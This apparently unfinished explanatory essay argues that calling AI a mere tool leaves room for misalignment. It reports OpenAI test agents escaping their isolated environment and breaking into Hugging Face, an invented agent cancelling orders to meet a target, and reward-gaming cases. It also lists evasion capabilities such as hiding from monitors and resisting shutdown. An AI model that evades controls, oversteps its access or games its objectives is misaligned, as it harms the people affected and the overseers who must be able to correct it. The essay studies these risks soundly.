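# The view of AI as a mere tool, and why it admits misuse but not misalignment

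## What it means to call AI a tool, and the kinds of risk at issue

The tool view is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are instruments, and that the harm they do comes from the people who make or use them. It appears mostly in arguments about regulation, often shortened to "AI is just a tool". People who hold it readily accept that criminals will use AI. Many find it much harder to accept that an AI system might act against the people who built or started it, and some think the idea makes no sense. Two break-ins from 2026 show how different these cases are.

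Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported breaches at seven or more financial institutions that exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. An AI agent is, roughly, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills".

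The second began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Nobody had told them to interact with Hugging Face. They coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

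The tool view easily explains the bank case. Someone wanted the data and used software to get it, much as a burglar uses a crowbar. Explaining the Hugging Face case the same way would require a person who wanted the break-in, but the people closest to it had put up a barrier to prevent anything of the kind. One can still trace the harm to them, since they ran the test with reduced safeguards, but they would be at fault for carelessness, whereas the bank hackers acted deliberately.

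The difference between these kinds of risk matters to pro-innovation policy writing, which treats freedom to build as the default and puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. An essay by the investor Marc Andreessen is a well-known example. If every harm comes from a person who misuses or mishandles AI, courts can already pursue that person under laws on fraud, hacking and negligence, and rules on building the systems look less necessary. A harm with no such person behind it would weaken the case against those rules.

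### Tools and agents

A tool, in the ordinary sense, is something a person uses for their own purposes. A phone app that translates a menu is a tool because it does nothing until the diner points the camera, and the diner decides what to order.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the word a more ambitious meaning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They view AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". The "can" is a statement of fact or a forecast, and the "should" is a recommendation. They explicitly present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can consistently accept one of these and reject another, for instance by thinking that the menu app is a tool but doubting that the most capable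 systems of 2035 will be.

An agent is an AI system that pursues an objective over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an office worker might give an agent a folder of receipts and ask for a finished expenses claim. The agent opens the files, reads the amounts, looks up the company's rules, fills in the form and submits it. A language model alone only produces text, so the actions depend on a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it memory, access to other programs and a loop in which to act. When the model's output contains a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and feeds the contents back to the model, which then outputs its next request. This repeats until the claim is done.

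Calling an AI system an agent does not imply that it has a mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines an agent as a system that uses other software and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". The report lists planning and deception among an AI system's possible capabilities, but uses these terms only for observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness.

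An AI system can be both a tool and an agent. According to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, a cybersecurity startup found that a group called CyberCartel had run a web of AI agents against more than 400 Latin American financial targets. They were agents in the technical sense, and the group used them as tools.

### Four causes of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. For example, a fraudster might call someone and use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs money at once. The system need not malfunction. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up their passwords. The attacker has AI scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a tailored message and then exploit the accounts it opens up. No single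 step is malicious, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, which is set out in the attacker's own code, outside the model. Whether a case is misuse therefore depends on the person's intent, which inspecting the AI system might never reveal.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a fault, a careless deployment or an unforeseen condition. For example, Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the inputs, which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.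 In validation, the tool could therefore use a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, but on a real ward it was meant to catch sepsis before the doctor did, when that information did not yet exist.

A useful definition of misalignment comes from two sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They write, "Misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user". They distinguish this from misuse, in which a user has ill intent, and from accidents, in which something breaks. In misalignment nobody has ill intent, and the system works as its makers designed it or as its user commanded, but the design or command fails to capture what they meant. For example, a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They also mention a real case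 in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to score very well by circling one area indefinitely and hitting the same targets, without ever going on to the finish line.

Applying this definition means comparing what the system did with what people wanted from it, whether or not the system wanted anything. Other definitions are more demanding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, refers to AI systems that pursue goals different from human intentions. Anyone who thinks software has no goals can reject that definition without looking at any cases, and the argument then becomes one about the word "goal". The boat agent acted against its developers' intent whatever one thinks about machine minds.

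The definition of misalignment needs the condition that nobody has ill intent. CyberCartel's agents ran on models from several companies, including Anthropic, and those companies presumably did not intend their models to be used to attack banks. The agents therefore acted against their developers' intent while doing exactly what their user wanted. Without the condition, the case would count as both misuse and misalignment, rather than only misuse. Prompt injection is also misuse under this condition. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reading the page on a user's behalf follows them. The agent then works against its user, but only because a person with bad intent arranged it.

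The border between misalignment and accident is less tidy. Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to misalignment:

- In goal misspecification, people give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want, like the points in the boat race. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right and no better at being right.
- In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

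Narayanan and Kapoor remark that a misaligned system works as designed or commanded. This describes the boat well but the coin agent poorly, because the agent learned a different rule in training even though the researchers had set the right task. Narayanan and Kapoor's core definition of misalignment, action against the intent of the developer or user, covers both.

One could argue that the sepsis tool was also misaligned, since it too learned something its makers had not wanted. A rough test is whether the system was competent. The coin agent travelled capably to the wrong place, while the sepsis tool was simply bad at its job. The test will not settle every case. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is open to argument because it involved both a skilled attack and a leaky test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor do take a position on a similar case. They count an agent that "escapes"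 and copies itself as a misalignment risk, even if the escape starts with a control failure at some inconspicuous company.

Systemic risk is harm that comes from the spread of AI across society and the economy, with no single system or user at fault. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite followed an online marketplace for freelance work. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs there had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. No client meant to hurt freelance writers, and the chatbot did what its users asked. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a single model can pose a "systemic risk" under the Act.

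### Loss of control is an outcome

Misuse, accident, misalignment and systemic risk are ways a harm can come about, while loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The closest familiar comparison is probably a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine until even its author cannot stop it.

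They list three conditions for such an outcome. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and getting round attempts to shut it down. It must have a propensity to use them in harmful ways. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access to do damage. Misalignment can produce the propensity, which is why the two ideas are so often discussed together, but a misaligned system that lacks the capabilities or the access would cause only minor problems.

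Loss of control can also have other causes. Someone could build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. A faulty update could lock the operators out of a system that runs a power grid. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, from a passive kind, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control. The passive kind is an extreme form of systemic risk, and it can happen without any system acting against anyone's intent.

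Misalignment without loss of control, however, is common. The boat agent, for example, threatened nobody. In the Hugging Face case the agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but Avcioglu reports that the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion, and then announced tighter restrictions on its tests. The lapse was serious, but the agents were still far from being beyond anyone's control.

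The claim that AI systems cannot be misaligned therefore sounds like, but is different from, the claim that no misaligned system will ever get beyond human control. The first claim is much stronger, and the boat agent is already a counterexample to it under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. The second is a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about it. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the result could be.

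### How other classifications divide the ground

The three published classifications of AI risk discussed here each have a category for misuse and one for systemic risk, but their other categories differ.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Bengio and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A category of its own | Falls under "malfunctions" | Something that makes every other risk worse |
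| Misalignment | A category of its own | Falls under "malfunctions", as a route to loss of control | A category of its own |
| Loss of control | The end of a chain that runs from capability through power | A kind of malfunction | Takeover scenarios appear on a separate scale of severity |

Malfunction needs the most care of these categories. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, which covers both the sepsis tool, an undisputed case, and the boat agent, a disputed one. That breadth is reasonable in a survey of risks, but it blurs an important difference in an argument about the tool view. Everyone agrees that tools such as brakes and ladders malfunction, and a person can accept this without conceding anything about systems that competently do what nobody asked for.

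Grey and Segerie classify risks separately by cause and by severity, which makes it easier to see that the same cause can lead to a small harm or an enormous one. The categories can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues say that a risk may fall under several of their headings, and Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can produce misalignment when someone corrupts a model's training.

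## Who says AI is only a tool, and what each writer claims

People who say AI is only a tool mean different things. Some mean that software is not the kind of thing that can have aims of its own. Others predict that people will keep control of it, or only insist that they should. How a writer treats misalignment depends largely on which of these they mean.

### Andreessen: code that people control

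Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website in June 2023. He describes AI as mathematics and software code that teach computers to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge much as people do. In his view, AI is a computer program like any other, and people own and control it as they do any other technology.

He goes through five risks that critics often raise: AI might kill everyone, ruin society through harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He rejects all but the last, and adds a sixth, that China will win global dominance in AI.

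He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it is not. He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI is code that people build, own, use and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

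The argument depends on the premise that only living things can have goals, and Andreessen offers little support for it beyond the remark about evolution. He also treats human control of AI as a plain fact, like the fact that people build and own it. But people can own something without controlling it, as a shipping company does when a vessel's steering fails. His opponents dispute whether people will stay in control of AI, so he needs to argue that they will.

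Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, and what would falsify it. This is a fair question for anyone who predicts that AI systems will turn on people, but it fits badly with the charge of a category error. If software cannot have goals, no test could support the fear. Asking for a test therefore makes sense only if it is still open whether software can have goals, and calling the fear a category error does not settle that.

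He also questions his opponents' motives. He borrows terms from Prohibition in the United States to divide campaigners for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. In his view, the sincere ones end up as cover for companies that want protection from competitors. He may be right about some of the lobbying, but campaigners' motives are not evidence about whether an AI system can act against its developer's intent.

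Andreessen writes "Technology is a tool" only when he reaches the risk he accepts as real. People have used tools since fire and rocks to cook food and build houses, he writes, and also to burn and bludgeon each other. He concludes that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and calls this "in some sense" a tautology. That is half right, because anyone can put a tool to bad use, more or less by definition. But the claim that AI makes crime easier is empirical, since not every better tool does so. A better saucepan does not make bank robbery easier. The South Korean bank breaches are evidence for the claim about AI, if the president's account of them is correct.

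His remedies follow from this view. Hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the police can try to prevent them and courts can punish them. If someone finds a new bad use, lawmakers can ban it. These legal remedies require a culprit. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence.

Andreessen accepts that people can misuse AI because it is a tool, but he rejects the idea of killer AI because AI is not alive. He never argues that being a tool prevents AI from being misaligned. The boat-racing agent was neither alive nor misused, and none of his five risks covers it.

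In the a16z essay, he uses "alignment" to mean efforts to stop AI from producing hate speech, misinformation and other output that critics consider harmful to society. He compares these efforts to the moderation of social media and asks whose values the systems would follow. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world" and does not want a small group of people to set its rules. This argument does not address why an AI system might behave in ways its designers did not intend, as the boat that went in circles did.

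### Narayanan and Kapoor: a description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out misalignment by definition. They use the phrase "normal technology" for all three parts of the thesis they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a "normal" technology, in the same broad class as electricity and the internet. A normal technology can still have large effects, as those two did when they transformed the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against people, hopeful or fearful, who picture AI as something like a separate species. They think viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate at present nor useful for understanding its effects on society.

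Narayanan and Kapoor predict that, for the foreseeable future, people and organisations will keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of many jobs. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, mainly because they think adoption is slow. They present this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They do not claim to predict what comes after the world they describe, and they point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully think about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

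Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They add that drastic measures aimed at controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

These claims need different kinds of support. Anyone can compare the description with the systems now in use, but only later events can test the prediction. The prescription rests on a judgement about the downsides of acting and of not acting. It also depends partly on the prediction, because advice to stay in control is useful only while people are able to follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor make one conceptual argument when they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they reject only the usual way of conceiving of it. Evidence could count for or against the rest of their case.

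### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) agree with Andreessen that today's models are not agents, but for very different reasons. The four authors come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, they group large models, including the language models behind chatbots, with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered.

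On this account, a language model resembles a market. The price of a loaf of bread reflects a vast amount about harvests, wages and fuel, but the shopper needs to know only the price. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail and nobody could work back from it to the facts. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of human writing by estimating which words tend to follow which, and can then produce new text from those patterns. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

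Farrell and colleagues also explain why people see chatbots as agents. They argue that storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters, and that chatbots are the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In their view, real agents, such as people and other animals, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas in light of evidence and set themselves new goals. Large models only sample and generate text and images, with no conception of truth or falsity, and Farrell and colleagues say that more data and computing power will not change this.

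They accept that an artificial system could in principle be an agent, since human brains manage it. Their thesis concerns large models, which they explicitly distinguish from "more agentive systems". The AI agents of 2026 combine a model with a scaffold, so a person could accept the thesis about models and still wonder whether it holds for the combination.

They also disagree with the tool view about blame. They write that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up. Nobody was misusing the statistics. They expect similar troubles from large models, such as a more uniform culture and greater power for the companies that own them. Earlier technologies of this kind needed libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators to keep their effects in check, so calling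 AI a cultural technology is a poor argument for leaving it unregulated.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that it is "a category error" to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. Andreessen uses the same phrase, but Farrell and Shalizi are not his allies. They quote his description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" as an example of the mythical thinking they want to replace.

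Farrell and Shalizi add that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, although people often talk as if they did. They also say that such systems are often indifferent, and sometimes hostile, to the interests of particular people. A benefits office, for example, can work against the person it exists to help without wanting anything. This weakens Andreessen's inference from "it has no goals" to "it is no threat", even though Farrell and Shalizi agree with him that large models have no goals.

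### Gil: a tool for now

Elad Gil, a technology investor, thinks the tool view is probably right in the short run and wrong in the long run. He distinguishes technology-level risk from species-level risk. At the technology level, AI resembles fire, cars or nuclear reactors, which are dangerous but worth having. Even if things went very badly, humanity could shut down every data centre and computer and start again. Gil says people who see only this kind of risk like to point out that AI is just matrix maths, or that someone can always pull the plug, and he thinks they are right for now.

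Gil's list of technology-level risks includes people who use AI to do harm, but also an AI system that begins to act for itself, uses the web to gather money and power, and manipulates society. So for Gil, a tool can act against the wishes of everyone involved and still be a tool, because people can switch it off.

Gil thinks AI would pose a risk to the human species only after one or two further changes. The first is that AI learns to write its own code and makes better and better copies of itself. Some copies would be harmless, but those best at replicating and seizing resources would spread, as in natural evolution. The second is advanced robotics, which Gil thinks might be enough by itself. AI without machines to act through depends on people to maintain its power supply and hardware, and robots that build their own factories would end that dependence. People and AI might then have to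 negotiate over who gets the output of a lithium mine, and Gil expects their interests to diverge eventually.

Andreessen and Gil both argue from evolution but reach opposite conclusions. Andreessen says that AI lacks a drive to survive because it never evolved, but Gil says that AI that copies and modifies itself would start to evolve. If Gil is right, Andreessen's argument fails for such AI, even if one accepts its premises.

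Gil's case is mostly an analogy with biology, and he offers no experiments. He cited GitHub Copilot as a sign that the first change was under way. The coding assistant wrote nearly 40% of the code in files where programmers had switched it on. Anthropic has since stated in its stock market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But a company that uses AI to write code still decides which model to train and release, while the evolution Gil fears would require copies that spread without anyone making that choice.

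### Executives and officials

Executives who call AI a tool often mean something more practical. Doug Hughes, chief executive of the education technology company Codio, told IT Brew (2026) in April, "I do believe it's just a tool". He called it "a power tool" and said the important question was how it would work with a company's other software, such as its sales database. He also said the industry was "miles and miles" from artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Hughes was describing the products of 2026, and his claim seems to depend partly on such a system being far off, so someone who thought it was close would have less reason to agree.

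By November the phrase had become part of a quarrel among the biggest AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries his full reply, in which he wrote that letting AI govern is a terrible idea, but that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is a separate matter on which his views are mixed. He also accused "some AI CEOs" of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products.

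Amodei named nobody, and he competes with the people he was probably criticising. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another competitor, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sided with him against the slogans. As Amodei quotes it, the slogan is that AI "should be" just a tool. People say that about something they think might become more than a tool, not about a hammer.

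The remarks Mills collected from his rivals are also about what ought to happen. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Someone certain that AI could never take charge would have little reason to say these things. Elon Musk does not share the others' hope, since he expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors".

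In September Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

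One reason Altman and Brockman give for limits is that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Andreessen takes it as fact that people control AI. Altman and Brockman think companies could lose control, and they propose restricting their own products to keep it. Shared limits would also bind their competitors, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in them.

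### After the incidents of 2026

Altman's proposal came four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the accompanying post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about". OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Altman does not say the break-in changed his mind, but given the order of events, it probably had some influence.

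The essays by Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and colleagues, and Gil all predate the break-in. Andreessen wrote three years before it, and the latest text, Farrell and Shalizi's restatement, came out two months before it. Andreessen could still say that the agents wanted nothing when they attacked Hugging Face, and no record of what they did would prove him wrong. Farrell and colleagues could say the same of the models inside the agents. That reply would help Narayanan and Kapoor less, because their definition of misalignment does not require a system to want anything. Gil could treat the break-in as an example of technology-level risk, since OpenAI was still able to stop the agents.

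| Writer | What AI is | Status of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Code that people own and control | Ruled out by definition if it requires goals; cases without goals have no place among his five risks |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A tool now and for the foreseeable future | Possible by definition; catastrophic cases judged highly speculative |
| Farrell and colleagues | Large models are cultural and social technologies | Goals of their own ruled out for large models; left open for future systems of other kinds |
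| Gil | A tool in the short run, possibly a new form of life later | Possible now but survivable; conflict with humans expected later |

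## Whether being a tool rules out misalignment

People who call AI a tool seldom spell out how that would rule out misalignment. Andreessen came close a few weeks after publishing his essay, when he spoke to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Machine intelligence, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, is "built to be a tool" and "has what we design into it". With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

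1. AI is a tool.
2. A tool does only what people direct it to do.
3. So any harm that AI does comes from someone's intent or from someone's error.

If AI is only a tool, any harm it causes seems to be either misuse, which people intend, or an accident, which comes from error. Misalignment, in which a system acts against the people who built and run it, therefore seems impossible.

The conclusion follows only if "tool" means the same thing in both premises. Otherwise the argument has the same flaw as this one: feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no crow has dark feathers. The first premise is true if "light" means "not heavy" and the second if it means "pale", but neither meaning makes both true.

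### Three senses of "tool"

"Tool" can describe what a thing is made of. In this material sense, a tool is a lifeless object with no wants of its own. AI seems to qualify, since it is code that runs on chips, and Andreessen pointed out to Thompson that anyone can buy textbooks explaining the mathematics. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, disagrees. He thinks it could be catastrophic to treat highly general AI as a tool rather than as a potential being, according to *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), published by Andreessen's own firm, a16z. Anyone who sides with Shear can reject the first premise. But the argument has a problem even if Shear is wrong, so we can grant that AI is lifeless code.

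"Tool" can also describe a role, in which case a tool is anything people use for their own purposes. A customs officer's sniffer dog is a tool in this sense, although it is alive and has desires of its own. AI is too, because people use it to write emails and check invoices.

Finally, "tool" can be used in the control sense, as a word for something that does what its holder directs. A screwdriver, for example, turns and stops when the hand holding it does.

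A tool with no wants of its own can still do harm that nobody directed. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* lists fire among the earliest tools and notes that it can be "used to burn down entire cities". Fire is not alive and wants nothing, but it can also burn down a city when nobody is using it for that purpose. In 1666, a fire that started in a London bakery destroyed most of the old city, though the baker had directed nothing of the kind.

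AI is a tool in the material sense and the role sense, but that does not make it a tool in the control sense. The premise that a tool does only what people direct is true only of tools in the control sense, so the argument needs AI to be one. The two sides disagree about whether it is, so taking it as a premise assumes what the argument is meant to show.

A week after the essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked the control claim in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He called it "obviously false" that people will completely control any system they build, and said that a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and attackers regularly find ways to make browsers run code that their programmers never meant them to run.

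Patel is right about complete control. A defender of the tool view can reasonably make a weaker argument that no tool obeys perfectly, that people still call a browser a tool, and that a security hole is simply a programmer's mistake. But once control comes in degrees, the argument no longer rules out misalignment. It becomes the claim that AI mostly does what people direct, and someone would have to measure how often it does.

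The comparison with ordinary bugs is also imperfect. When a browser malfunctions, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible. Developers choose a language model's data and training process, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, mentions chatbots that invented court decisions when people asked them about case law. Nobody designed them to do that. "It has what we design into it" is therefore only partly true of a trained system, which also has whatever else the training produced.

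In Fortune's (2023) summary, Andreessen sees AI as just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. That is a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, which answered a person's message and then did nothing until the next one. With an agent, a person may type one instruction, and the software around the model may then prompt it hundreds of times without anyone reading the prompts.

It is also unclear who directs the tool. Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, and Shear wants AI that can refuse harmful ones. A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email is following its developer's directions over its user's. "A tool does only what people direct" must then mean that the system follows someone's directions, though not necessarily the user's.

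### The charge of a category error

Andreessen also argues, without using the word "tool", that the fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error. If the same is true of misalignment, the three senses of "tool" hardly matter, because misalignment would make no sense regardless of what AI is.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "category-mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In one of his examples, someone learning about cricket is told what the bowler, the batsmen and the fielders do, then asks which player is responsible for team spirit. No player is, because team spirit has to do with how keenly the players do their jobs and is not a separate job. More broadly, people make a category error when they attribute to something a property it could not have, such as a weight to a Tuesday. If a claim is a category error, evidence is irrelevant to it, just as watching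 more cricket would not reveal a player responsible for team spirit.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of misalignment, software can be misaligned without being alive or desiring anything. All the intentions in the definition belong to people. The software only has to act, and programs act in the relevant sense whenever they send an email or move a file.

The futurist Ross Dawson similarly argues in his *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article* that an AI system without explicit volition may still act in ways that do not align with what people want, and that whether AI will come alive has no direct bearing on whether it might kill anyone.

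Andreessen's charge is fair against the stories he aims it at, in which software develops a mind of its own and turns on people. If someone predicts that AI will come to resent its makers, he can reasonably ask what resentment would amount to in a program. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, an investor who is otherwise a fan complains that the line about AI not being alive is the only thing Andreessen says about the issue itself. That is slightly unfair, because he also appeals to evolution and asks for a test. But he relies mostly on that line, and it doesn't answer a worry that doesn't depend on AI being alive.

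Andreessen does not stick to the strict usage himself. The same essay promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", and Jacobs objects that it cannot be that and also be mere code. A charitable reader will take Andreessen to mean that the tutor will behave as a patient person does, whatever is or is not going on inside it. That is a sensible way to talk, but the people he criticises can talk that way too. If a program can be patient in the sense that it behaves patiently, it can have a goal in the sense that it keeps steering towards the same result when something gets in the way.

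Ryle's view of the mind makes him an awkward ally for Andreessen. He used the idea of a category mistake to attack the picture of the mind as a hidden thing behind a person's behaviour. Philosophers often class him as a moderate behaviourist, because he explained beliefs and wants largely by how people tend to act. On an account like that, whether a system has goals depends on what it does and would do, which people can observe. Ryle was writing about people and might well have refused to extend the account to software. But a reader who takes the charge of a category mistake from him cannot simply assume that goals require something internal that software lacks.

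### An agent that ends late deliveries

An invented example shows how little misalignment requires. The owner of an online shop gives an agent access to the order system and tells it to cut late deliveries to zero. Of the shop's 1,000 orders to deliver, 50 will be late, so the agent cancels those 50.

| What the agent could do | Late deliveries | Customers who get their order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1,000 |
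| Move the 50 orders to a faster courier | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cancel the 50 orders | 0 | 950 |

The owner obviously wanted something like the faster courier. But the instruction mentioned only late deliveries, and cancelling cuts those from 5% to zero just as the faster courier would, although no parcel arrives any sooner. If the faster courier charges an extra £10 per parcel and the owner has also asked the agent to keep costs down, cancelling fits the instructions even better, because it avoids £500 in extra charges.

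Nobody meant any harm, and no code failed, since the order system processed each cancellation correctly. The agent compared ways of lowering a number and chose one, without wanting anything in the human sense. Yet the result goes against what the owner intended, and 50 customers who would have received their parcels a day or two late now have nothing. This is misalignment by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, and a fairly ordinary case of it.

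The example also shows that the premise that a tool does only what people direct is ambiguous. If "direct" refers to the owner's words, the premise holds, because the agent did what the owner said, but a tool can then do the opposite of what people want and still satisfy the premise. If "direct" refers to what the owner meant, the premise is false, because the agent did something else.

A defender of the argument can still conclude that every harm comes from someone's intent or someone's error, because the owner's careless wording was an error. That is fair, but the careless wording caused the misalignment. The conclusion is therefore compatible with misalignment, and accepting it is not yet a reason to think misalignment impossible.

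Some people will find the example silly, because a capable system would surely know that the owner did not want cancellations. Andreessen raises this objection against the more extreme paperclip problem, in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. He told Stratechery that this story contains a logical fallacy, because the AI has to be clever enough to get round every control and build its own energy sources and chips, yet so stupid that it cares about nothing except paperclips.

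People who worry about a paperclip-maximizing AI reply that a system's ability and its goals can vary independently, a view called orthogonality. A chess program, for example, plays better than any human, but improving its play would not lead it to evaluate whether chess is worth playing. Being good at achieving goals is different from being good at choosing them, so the combination Andreessen describes is odd but not contradictory.

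Thompson, who mostly agreed with Andreessen, noticed that Andreessen relies on a similar split between intelligence and drives. Andreessen thinks AI will be extremely intelligent but have no will or drive, because it did not evolve. Thompson asked whether this was "an orthogonality face-off". Andreessen answered by comparing his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, but that comparison does not address the question. If intelligence can exist without drives, as Andreessen's argument requires, it is hard to see why intelligence must always come with good sense about goals.

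His other reply is better. He points out that people can already have moral arguments with language models, and that the models are good at it. So he thinks it is wrong to imagine an AI that pursues a simple-minded goal and is incapable of moral reasoning. This should reduce worry about crude misunderstandings. A model trained on a lot of human writing is more likely than an older optimising program to take into account that customers want their parcels. If the shop owner asked it whether people prefer a late parcel to no parcel, it would almost certainly answer correctly.

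But giving the right answer and acting on it are separate abilities. The agent's training may reward it much more for reaching targets than for respecting the considerations it can recite when asked. How far understanding carries over into behaviour has to be tested in experiments on working agents, and Andreessen's observation about conversations does not settle the question.

### What a probability of zero does

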